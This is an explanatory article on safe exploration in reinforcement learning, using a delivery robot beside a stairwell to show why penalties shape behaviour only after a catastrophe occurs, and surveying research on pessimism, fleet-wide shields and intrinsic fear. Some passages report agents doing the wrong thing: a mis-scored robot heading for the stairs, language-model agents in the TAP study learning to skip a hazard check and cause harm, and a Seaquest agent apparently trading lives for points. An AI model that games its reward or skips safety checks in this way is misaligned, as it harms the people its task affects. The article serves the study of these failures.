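# Why penalties teach an AI agent to avoid catastrophes only after catastrophes have occurred in training

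## How an agent learns from rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind AI assistants. If one possible result would be a disaster, they usually give it a very low score. However, the agent receives that score only after the disaster, or a simulated copy of it, has happened. AI safety researchers study how an agent can try unfamiliar things without making a ruinous mistake, a problem they call safe exploration.

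### A robot, a floor and a stairwell

For example, a delivery robot might take parcels from a mail room to a desk on the same floor. The floor is a grid of squares, and a stairwell with no railing runs beside the shortest route.

The robot is the agent, and everything around it is the environment. At each step the robot is in some state, here the square it occupies, and takes an action, here a move north, south, east or west. The environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the designer sets the reward at 10 for a delivery, 0 for an ordinary move and −1,000 for a fall down the stairs. The −1,000 is a penalty, a large negative reward for a disaster or an attempt at one. A violation is any event, real or simulated, that triggers the penalty or breaks a safety limit. Training changes the robot's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

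An episode is one run. It ends when the robot reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no further reward in that episode. Here, both a delivery and a fall end the episode, and somebody then puts the robot back in the mail room.

The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen, so quicker routes score slightly higher. Discounting shrinks penalties in the same way. A 1,000-point penalty a hundred steps ahead counts for about 366 points now if γ is 0.99, and for less than 0.03 points if γ is 0.9.

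A robot that always repeated its best-known route would never find a better one, so it also needs to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In the simplest method, called ε-greedy, the robot usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one at random. With ε = 0.1 and four directions to choose from, a robot on a square beside the stairwell steps into it one time in forty, however much it has learned about the stairs. If the route passes three such squares, the chance of a fall is roughly 7% on every trip.

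### The value update

Many agents keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Researchers write it Q(s,a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the simplest case the estimates sit in a table with one entry per pair of state and action; for large problems a neural network replaces the table. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one entry after every step:

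new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

- s is the square the robot was in, and a is the move it made.
- r is the reward that came back, and s′ is the square where the robot ended up.
- max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry among all the actions a′ open to the robot in that new square, in other words the best return it can currently expect from there. If the episode has ended, this term is zero.
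- γ discounts that future return by one step.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error to correct at once.

The part in square brackets is the error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The new estimate is one real reward plus the value predicted in the table for the next square.

With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every table entry starting at 0, the robot receives 10 for the final move to the desk on its first successful trip, and the entry for that move rises to 5. The earlier moves on the route earned nothing and led to squares whose entries were still 0, so their own entries stay at 0. On the second trip, the next-to-last move leads to a square with an entry of 5, so its own entry becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The entry for the final move then rises from 5 to 7.5. The effect of the reward spreads back from the desk by one square per trip.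 The same formula applies to falls. The entry for stepping into the stairwell from a given square stays at 0 until the robot first falls that way, when it drops to −500.

Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the policy determines which state-action pairs the agent visits, and so which entries it updates. The proof that Q-learning reaches correct values requires the agent to keep updating every entry, including those for moves into the stairwell on this floor.

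An agent that has learned the correct values can still fall as long as it keeps exploring. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid much like the robot's, in which a cliff lies along the shortest path. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning found the values of the best route, which runs along the edge, but the agent's random moves still made it fall occasionally. A related algorithm, Sarsa, counts those random moves when it scores an action, so it settled on a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward per episode during training.

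Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely when a high return followed it and less likely when a low one did. They too learn only from actions the agent has taken.

### Learning with and without predictions

The agent described so far is model-free, meaning it learns values or actions directly from experience without predicting what a move will cause. The robot's table might hold −500 for "east" on a certain square but contain nothing about stairs, gravity or where the robot would land.

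A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and uses it to simulate actions before taking them. Murphy describes the agent as first learning how states follow one another and what rewards they bring, then working out a policy from the learned model, often alternating between the two steps. One advantage is that the agent can learn from fewer interactions, whereas model-free methods may need a very large number to arrive at a good policy. Another is safety, because the model might predict a fall that has never occurred. Whether it does depends on how accurate the model is near the stairs, where a careful robot has collected the least data.

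### Bad actions and catastrophic ones

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once, including during training. This definition draws on research into human intervention, in which a person watches an agent and stops its dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, "even at the start of training". In their driving example, a learner car may go too slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Similarly, a delivery robot will at first take long detours, bump into bins and stop at the wrong desk, but it must never fall down the stairs onto a person.

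This definition leaves the boundary to a person's judgement, not a formula. I think this matches how people treat such outcomes, but it is hard to reconcile with rewards, which put every outcome on one scale.

If each delivery earns 10 points, a fall that somehow allowed 101 extra deliveries would raise the robot's total, but the definition rules out such a trade-off.

Much of the formal work uses a weaker standard than "never once". In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, for example, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) assign a cost to harmful events and require the expected cost to stay within a fixed budget in every episode, with high probability. They still tolerate poor performance during learning but not a breach of the budget, although a budget above zero permits some harm.

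### Harm during training and harm after deployment

The robot can fall during training or later, when it is working with a finished policy. Which falls matter depends on where the robot is trained.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. They train it entirely in simulation, where it can fall any number of times. They remark that existing methods can do without explicit safety limits in a laboratory, "where a fall costs a reset", but that nobody can recover the machine on the Moon. They aim to prevent harm after deployment and treat safety violations during training as data.

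*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that train during deployment and points out that they are exploring all the time. Such an agent does not know exactly how its surroundings will respond, so any action may have a result it did not predict, and that result may be catastrophic. When a delivery robot learns in a working office, a fall in its first hour injures people just as a fall in its second year would.

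A method can therefore produce a good policy through an unacceptable training process. For example, a robot might fall a thousand times on the real stairs during training and then never fall again.

### Catastrophes with an early cause

The robot at the edge of the stairwell can still avoid falling by turning away. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and illustrate them with the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. If the catastrophe is that the paddle gets too close to the bottom of the screen, the player can prevent it with one upward move at the last moment. But when the ball is about to pass the paddle, the player often can't avoid losing the point, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier.

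If the robot is carrying a heavy load at speed, it may need eight metres to stop. Six metres from the stairs, it has not yet fallen, but no action can prevent the fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The paper's example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer brake in time. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes the same distinction in medicine, separating a patient's dead-end state from the bad outcome that follows it.

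Early causes are awkward for the value update. The penalty arrives at the bottom of the stairs, while the mistake was to speed up at the far end of the corridor. Because the formula takes the highest entry in the next state, one untried action that still stands at zero is enough to make an irrecoverable state look harmless. The blame moves back a step only after the robot has tried every action there and fallen each time. (A neural network may shorten this by generalising from one action to another, though nothing guarantees that it will.)

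### Why designers reach for penalties

Penalties are popular mainly because they require so little of the designer. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, observe that failure is often easy to define even where it is hard to avoid. Anyone can write down "the robot is at the bottom of the stairs". Listing the irrecoverable states is much harder because, as Thomas and colleagues note, it requires knowledge of how the system moves, such as its braking distance, its load and the grip of the floor. With a penalty, the designer specifies only the bad result, and the agent has to discover what leads to it.

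Ending the episode at a violation is just as simple. The agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, which acts as a penalty. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) calls this the most straightforward way to handle safety limits and notes that researchers already used it to speed up learning. It also works with standard algorithms. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose a version of it partly because they could run PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, without modification. They took that version from *CaT* (2024), which doesn't always end the episode at a violation but ends it with a probability that grows with the violation's size. Ending the episode at every small violation can make an agent too cautious, and it teaches the agent nothing about how to recover.

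Both devices can encourage the wrong behavior if the numbers are badly chosen. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point per step to make the robot work faster, and a fall ends the episode with no further penalty. A thirty-step delivery then returns 10 − 30 = −20, while a fall after three steps returns −3, so the best policy is to head for the stairs. *ROSARL* (2023) contains a small example of this problem. When the penalty for the unsafe state is 1, the best policy goes straight there to avoid the negative rewards of staying elsewhere. It avoids the unsafe state only when the penalty is above 2.

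How large is large enough? Thomas and colleagues derive an answer for a setting without chance events, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C points at every step from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, the best policy always avoids unsafe actions when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

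With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total of those losses must exceed about 11 points when H is 10, about 173 when H is 100, and about 15,000 when H is 500. The penalty has to be larger to outweigh discounting when the cause is earlier.

Massiani and colleagues prove more generally, also for systems without chance events, that a large enough finite penalty always makes the best policy safe wherever safety is still possible. They warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. Their theorem, like the formula for C, concerns the best policy for a given set of rewards. It does not explain how an agent that starts with a table full of zeros would learn that policy.

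## Why a penalty has no effect until it is incurred

Two copies of the delivery robot run on identical floors, but the penalty for a fall is −100 for one and −1,000,000 for the other. Everything else is the same, including the random numbers that pick their exploratory moves. As before, a delivery earns 10, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every table entry starts at 0. The last two squares on the route are B and C. The robot moves east from B to C, then east again to the desk. The stairwell is south of B.

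Both robots deliver their parcels on the first three trips. On the fourth, an exploratory move sends them south from B.

| After trip | East from B (both robots) | East from C (both robots) | South from B, penalty −100 | South from B, penalty −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (delivery) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (delivery) | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (delivery) | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (fall) | 4.5 | 8.75 | −50 | −500,000 |

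The penalty affects the update only through the reward r. On the first three trips, r was 0 or 10 for both robots, so their tables stayed equal. With equal tables and the same random numbers, both robots make the same next move. Their floors are identical, so the move has the same result, and the tables are still equal after the next update. This continues for as long as neither robot falls, even over thousands of trips. The designer wrote the penalty into the program that computes the rewards, but the robot can't read that program and receives only its output.

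The tables first differ after the fall, and even then the two robots may behave alike, because both already rated east above south on square B. Both keep choosing east and still step south one time in forty by chance. The size of the penalty matters more under Sarsa, an algorithm whose value estimates include the effect of the robot's random moves. A one-in-forty chance of a fall subtracts 2.5 points on average with the smaller penalty and 25,000 with the larger one. A delivery is worth only 10 points, so the robot with the larger penalty should learn to take the long way round, while the other may not.

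Policy-gradient methods behave the same way, because they also adjust the policy only from rewards the agent has received. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language-model agents trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs each task several times and compares the rewards within that group of runs. The tasks were harmless requests, but a few contained a hidden hazard that the agent could discover by checking first, which slightly reduced its reward. When no run in a group did harm, the penalty had no effect, and the lower reward for checking pushed the agent towards skipping the check.

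They also multiplied every negative reward by eight. The agents still did harm in 94% to 96% of the test episodes that contained a hazard, compared with about 99% under the original penalty and 79% to 92% before any training. These agents had encountered simulated harm during training, but GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. So if one run in a group of eight does harm and the other seven score alike, the harmful run ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, whether the penalty is 100 points or a million.

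### Two worlds that produce the same data

A more sophisticated algorithm would have the same problem. Suppose the robot has never opened the door at the end of the corridor. The door could lead to a goods lift that would double the number of deliveries or, in a building identical in every other respect, to the open stairwell.

Until the robot opens the door, both buildings produce exactly the same data, so any learner has the same probability q of ever opening it in both. The robot therefore falls with probability q in the building with the stairwell, and never reaches the lift with probability 1 − q in the building with the lift. Lowering either probability raises the other. The penalty cannot help the robot choose, because the robot gets no data about the penalty before it opens the door.

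*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In its version, one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions.

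In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove a formal version of this argument. In each of T rounds, their agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance from them. Suppose every situation the agent meets is at distance T from the familiar ones, and consider two possible worlds. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad world.

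If L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that commits once loses 999 points in the bad world, and an agent that abstains in every round gives up 1,000 points in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent loses at least about 500 points on average, whatever it does. This loss grows in proportion to T, so it never becomes small compared with the number of rounds.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what happens if an agent accepts the risk and explores. They consider agents whose performance is guaranteed, in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate, to eventually approach the best still possible from their current position. To meet this guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything forever. They prove that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an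 agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation. An agent at the bottom of the stairs still satisfies the guarantee, because no policy does any better from that position.

Most theory avoids this result by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, for example because somebody carries the robot back to the mail room after each fall. This assumption is reasonable for a video game, but it excludes catastrophes by definition.

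The agent needs something other than trial and error to tell the two buildings apart. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the existing options into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that guarantees of safety during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

### The arithmetic of rare catastrophes

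The robot with ε = 0.1 falls fairly soon. Other catastrophes need a coincidence. A wheel might slip at the top of the stairs just as somebody is standing below. If such an event has probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, then n steps pass without one with probability

(1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million and 100,000 training steps, about 90% of training runs would include no catastrophe and would therefore produce a policy unaffected by the penalty. If the company then installed 10,000 of these robots and each took 100,000 steps, they would take a billion steps in total and, at the same rate, cause about 1,000 catastrophes.

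The chance of seeing no catastrophe falls slowly with more training. It is still 37% after a million steps and reaches 5% after about three million.

A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 points should lower the value of a move by 1 point. In the nine runs without a catastrophe, the table contains no deduction. In the tenth, the deduction is far too large. With α at 0.5, a single accident takes off about 500,000 points, and the robot may abandon a corridor that was worth using by the designer's own numbers.

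Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address this shortage of data in finance. They fit a curve to the losses above a threshold, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and market crashes. They then use the curve to estimate the average of the worst losses. In a test on hedging against market movements, policies trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the raw data. However, the method needs some large losses to extrapolate from, and a robot that has always passed the stairs safely has none.

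The same calculation applies to testing a finished policy. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one accident would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. Even then, a car that averages one accident per 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without an accident.

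In their experiments, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand upright still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 50,000 random episodes would have had about a 63% chance of including no falls.

### How many violations does learning take?

An agent that must try an action to learn that it is unsafe will commit some violations. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study how many violations such an agent commits. In their simplest setting, the agent chooses among K machines. Each round, it pulls one machine's lever and sees whether damage occurred. Machine a causes damage with probability μ_a, which the agent doesn't know. M of the machines are unsafe, meaning that μ_a is above zero.

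Their algorithm, the "flawless inspector", starts with a list of every machine, and the agent pulls only machines on the list. When a machine causes damage, the agent permanently crosses it off. A safe machine never causes damage, so the agent never crosses one off by mistake.

They measure exposure, the number of times the agent pulls an unsafe machine, whether or not that pull does damage. They prove that the expected exposure never exceeds

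Σ 1/μ_a, summed over the M unsafe machines

The proof is short:

- The expected exposure is the sum of the expected pulls of each unsafe machine.
- Let m be the expected number of pulls up to and including a machine's first damage. The first pull always counts. With probability 1 − μ_a it does no damage and the wait starts again. So m = 1 + (1 − μ_a)m, which gives m = 1/μ_a.
- The agent never pulls a machine after its first damage, so it cannot make more pulls than that, however long it runs. Adding up over the unsafe machines gives the bound.

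If three unsafe machines have damage probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 expected pulls, including three damaging events, one for each machine. The number of damaging events does not depend on the probabilities. A machine that does damage one time in a million would add a million pulls to the bound but only one damaging event.

Castellano and colleagues also bound the time needed to find every unsafe machine. If the row also contains seven safe machines and the agent picks at random from its list, the search takes at most about 1,270 rounds on average.

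They concede that without a model "unsafe events during training are unavoidable", but show that the total number of these events can be finite. In the usual version of the problem, the agent looks for the best machine, and its total loss compared with always choosing that machine grows without limit. Finding out which machines are unsafe is easier, because one damaging event is enough to show that a machine is unsafe. A finite total is useful to a factory that can replace three broken levers, but if each damaging event is a death, the algorithm has failed three times.

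The agent also can't tell when it has finished. A machine that has done no damage in 10,000 pulls might be safe, but a machine that does damage on average once in a million pulls would also have a 99% chance of doing none in 10,000.

Castellano and colleagues extend the method to problems with many states, such as the robot's floor. The agent keeps a second table, in which an action's entry is −∞ if the agent has identified it as unsafe and 0 otherwise. Even this infinite penalty has no effect at the start, because every entry begins at 0 and changes only after damage. Once every action in a state has an entry of −∞, any action that leads to that state also gets an entry of −∞, with no further damage.

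The agent must still take each directly damaging action once to learn that it is damaging. If twenty moves lead straight into the stairwell, a robot with this table falls twenty times before it has found them all. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state, which in practice requires a simulator or a person to move the robot from place to place.

Agents can learn from one another's catastrophes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) proposes a database of actions that have already caused a catastrophe. Entries are never removed, and the designers check every new policy against the database so that no other robot repeats the mistake. With such a database, the twenty falls are the total for the whole fleet, but each one still has to happen to some robot before it can be recorded.

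An agent can also leave many unsafe actions untested if its policy would never choose them anyway. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, show that an agent starting from a given policy needs to rule out only the unsafe actions that are closer to that policy than the best safe action. They tested this on a toy hovercraft that moves in one dimension. After 196 samples in 20 episodes, including four failures, it had learned to act safely from almost every state where safety was possible.

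### What the argument assumes

Saunders and colleagues state that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The argument applies to an agent that knows the penalty only through experience, has no world model and carries nothing over from similar cases. Each of these conditions fails in some practical settings.

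**The agent knows the penalty only through experience.** A designer can remove this condition by writing −1,000,000 into the table for every move into the stairwell before training starts, or by forbidding those moves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that real projects often do this. The paper illustrates the value of prior knowledge with a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. The person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

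This solves the problem for one stairwell on a known floor, and designers should do it where they can. However, it requires the designer to list the dangerous actions, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider it infeasible to define all the bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment, let alone everything that might cause them.

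**The agent has no world model.** A robot that can predict a fall, and knows how the designer scores falls, can learn to avoid falling without ever having fallen. Saunders and colleagues compare this with chemists, who avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever touched. The example of the two buildings still applies, because a model trained on identical data makes the same prediction about the door in both buildings and is wrong in one of them. World models are useful because the two kinds of building are not equally common. A door with a picture of stairs usually leads to stairs, so a model that has learned this from other doors will probably be right about a new one.

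When the robot falls from one square, a table changes only one entry, but a neural network usually lowers its estimates for neighbouring squares as well, so the robot may need two falls rather than twenty. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) identified actions that had turned out badly across a set of earlier tasks and used this information to make exploration safer in later, similar tasks. The agent avoided some bad actions in the new tasks because they had already led to bad outcomes in the old ones. Generalisation of this sort reduces the number of violations and makes them happen earlier, but it still requires a first violation to learn from.

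An agent can sometimes generalise from good experience alone. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If committing earned 0.5 in one situation and L is 0.1, it must earn at least 0.2 in a situation three units away, so the agent can safely try it there. Their algorithm is less strict. It commits anywhere in a trusted region around the familiar situations unless the evidence already shows that committing is harmful, and the radius of that region grows with the number of rounds. The assumption about L is little help at the stairwell, where one step takes the robot from a reward of 0 to a reward of −1,000,000. L would have to be about a million per square, so the robot could learn almost nothing about one square from good experience on the square next to it.

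Neural networks can also generalise in the wrong direction. The squares beside the stairs lie on the shortest route and have high values, so a network may also assign a high value to the step into the stairwell. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten networks trained on the same few data points gave very different answers between those points. It concludes that nobody can predict whether the estimate for an untried action will be too high or too low.

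### Pessimistic starting values

Before the first fall, the table entry's starting value determines how the robot treats the stairwell. In the example at the beginning, a starting value of 0 was slightly pessimistic, because a successful delivery made the moves on the route worth more than 0. So after the second trip, both robots preferred east to south on square B. They would have avoided a harmless shortcut for the same reason.

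This reverses if the robot loses 1 point for each step. The first move east from B then lowers the entry for that move to −0.5. The entry for south, which the robot has never tried, is still 0, so south now looks better than east. Sooner or later the robot follows its table into the stairwell, with either penalty. Many exploration methods deliberately favor untried actions. Rashid and colleagues, for example, add a bonus to each action that is largest when the agent has never tried it. Such methods learn quickly in games, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that they make no attempt to avoid danger.

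If every entry started at −1,000,000, the agent would treat each untried action as a catastrophe until it learned otherwise. One difficulty is that its first action is also untried. Rashid and colleagues describe an agent with two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1, whose estimated values both start at 0. The agent picks one at random, finds that it is better than 0, and repeats it forever if it never explores. Half the time it gets stuck with the worse action. If one of the two actions were a catastrophe instead, the same agent would avoid it half the time, by luck.

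Pessimism therefore needs at least one action that the agent already knows to be harmless, such as standing still. If standing still has a value of 0 and every other entry is set to −1,000,000, the robot never falls, but it also never leaves the mail room. It learns nothing about the corridor by standing still, so the other entries never improve.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) contains an extreme version of this result for Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for every possible world and update those probabilities as data arrive. If the starting probabilities are bad enough, such an agent can follow almost any fixed policy forever, as long as the policy keeps earning some reward. The agent believes that any departure from the policy would end its rewards permanently, and because it never departs, it never finds out that it is wrong.

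Cohen and Hutter propose a less drastic form of pessimism. Their agent considers a set of plausible world models and picks the policy whose worst outcome across those models is best. A single setting makes the agent more pessimistic by adding models to the set. Under an assumption about the models available to the agent, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. They acknowledge that pessimism discourages exploration, so they let the agent hand control to a mentor, a trusted supervisor that may be a human or an existing safe policy.

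## Why one catastrophe is not enough

The robot that fell on its fourth trip has now received the penalty. If it stores its estimates in a table, the entry for moving south from B changes only when the robot makes that move, so an entry of −500,000 will still be there after a million more deliveries. The robot may still fall by chance, but its estimate for the stairwell won't be higher than its estimate for the corridor.

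Most practical agents use a neural network instead. A network has no separate entry for each action. It computes every estimate from one shared set of weights, so an update based on one situation also shifts the estimates for others. This sharing spreads the lesson of a fall to neighbouring squares, but it also lets ordinary trips gradually undo that lesson:

1. The robot falls, and training on the fall lowers the network's estimate for the stairwell.
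2. The robot avoids the stairwell, so its new experience contains no falls.
3. The old examples of falls drop out of the training data, or shrink to a negligible share of it.
4. Updates on other squares shift the estimate for the stairwell, and nothing pushes it back.
5. The estimate eventually rises above the alternatives, and the robot falls again.

Researchers call losing the lesson "catastrophic forgetting". "Catastrophic" refers to how thoroughly a network can lose what it learned earlier, whether or not the earlier learning involved danger.

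The drift in step 4 is fast. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using deep Q-networks (DQNs), which run Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. On Atari video games, a single update on 32 remembered moves changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the score was no longer improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. By contrast, when classic table methods solved small problems, the preferred action in an average state changed about once during all of training.

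This drift also makes the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues found that DQNs often learned well without random moves (ε set to zero), because their preferences changed so often that they tried many actions anyway. Switching off random moves therefore does not guarantee that the robot will avoid the stairs. However, Schaul and colleagues expect the drift to favour actions that already look nearly as good as the best one, which should protect the agent while its estimate for the stairwell is still very low.

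Many agents slow the cycle with a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw random batches for training. If the buffer holds only the latest million steps, it contains no falls once the robot has gone a million steps without one. Keeping every step only delays the problem, because falls become a smaller share of the buffer as it grows. With ten falls among 100 million stored steps, a random batch of 32 would include a fall about once in every 312,500 batches.

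### The hill in Adventure Seeker

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016) that a large negative reward does not solve the problem for a typical DQN, because the penalty stops discouraging the agent once the replay buffer no longer holds the catastrophes. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember not to hit them.

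They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position s runs from 0 to 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to s. A player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the episode and prevents any further reward.

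The solution is to go left above a single threshold and right below it. If the threshold were 0.9, the player could collect about 0.9 points per turn almost indefinitely.

The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player in the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. While the player is safe, higher positions have earned more reward in all its recent experience, and the network presumably extends this trend to the edge. The researchers suspect that rewards in real tasks have the same shape. For example, a robot barber might earn more for a closer shave until it cuts the customer.

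### A separate memory for danger

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network trained only to recognise danger. This network, called the fear model, estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of moves. That number is called the fear radius.

The fear model has its own memory, split into a danger buffer and a safe buffer. If a catastrophe occurs on turn 200 and the fear radius is 5, the five states before it go into the danger buffer and the earlier ones go into the safe buffer. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, so dangerous states always make up half of its training data, even if the last catastrophe was millions of steps ago. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep every example.

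The agent then subtracts the fear from its learning target, the value towards which each update moves Q(s,a):

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The fear factor λ (lambda) scales the penalty for estimated danger. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the agent lost 20 points for moving into a state with an estimated 50% chance of catastrophe, in a game that gives at most 1 point per turn. The agent loses these points whenever it goes near the edge, whether or not it falls, so its main network keeps learning to avoid the edge without a new catastrophe.

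A fear penalty might make a good policy worse, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the original best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction p of the time, the best policy under the modified rewards has an average reward per step at most λp lower than the original's. This is because the penalty would lower the original policy's score by at most λp, the new policy must do at least as well under the modified rewards, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. With p = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 when λ = 0.5, but it could be as much as 0.4 when λ = 40, so the limit guarantees little. The proof compares best policies, so it does not show that a network will find or keep one.

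In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Lipton and colleagues also tested Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate, and agents with intrinsic fear did far better.

The fear radius turned out to be important in Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only for the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Those states were already irrecoverable, like the robot with a heavy load six metres from the stairs. A radius of 20 gave the agent time to correct its course. (Warning signs can be useful for learning even where no catastrophe follows, which is a separate subject.)

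The results on three Atari games were mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5.

- In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and lost fewer lives.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. This is mainly a gain in learning speed, and says little about forgetting.
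- In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a policy that trades lives for points. If so, forgetting was not its problem. Even if an agent remembers the danger, enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty when λ is finite.

As a simpler fix, they also tried replaying catastrophic states more often when training an ordinary DQN on the toy problems. This did no better than the plain DQN. They give no figures, but conclude that the agent needs the wider danger zone. Extra replay likely didn't help because a replayed fall corrects only the value of the final step over the edge. The agent has to turn back earlier, and the estimates for those earlier states can still drift.

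### The learning-rate test in Pong

Saunders and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training an agent on Pong and treating any move that brought the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. They penalized each attempt, blocked it before it took effect, and counted the attempts. They used a policy-gradient method, which normally picks each move at random according to the probabilities in its policy. The agent kept attempting catastrophes even after it had mastered the game.

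The agent might have been picking a bad move by chance, or continued training might have been damaging its policy. Saunders and colleagues removed each of these plausible causes in turn. To remove chance, they made the agent always take its most probable move. To stop training, they set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network.

| How the agent picks a move | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
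|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

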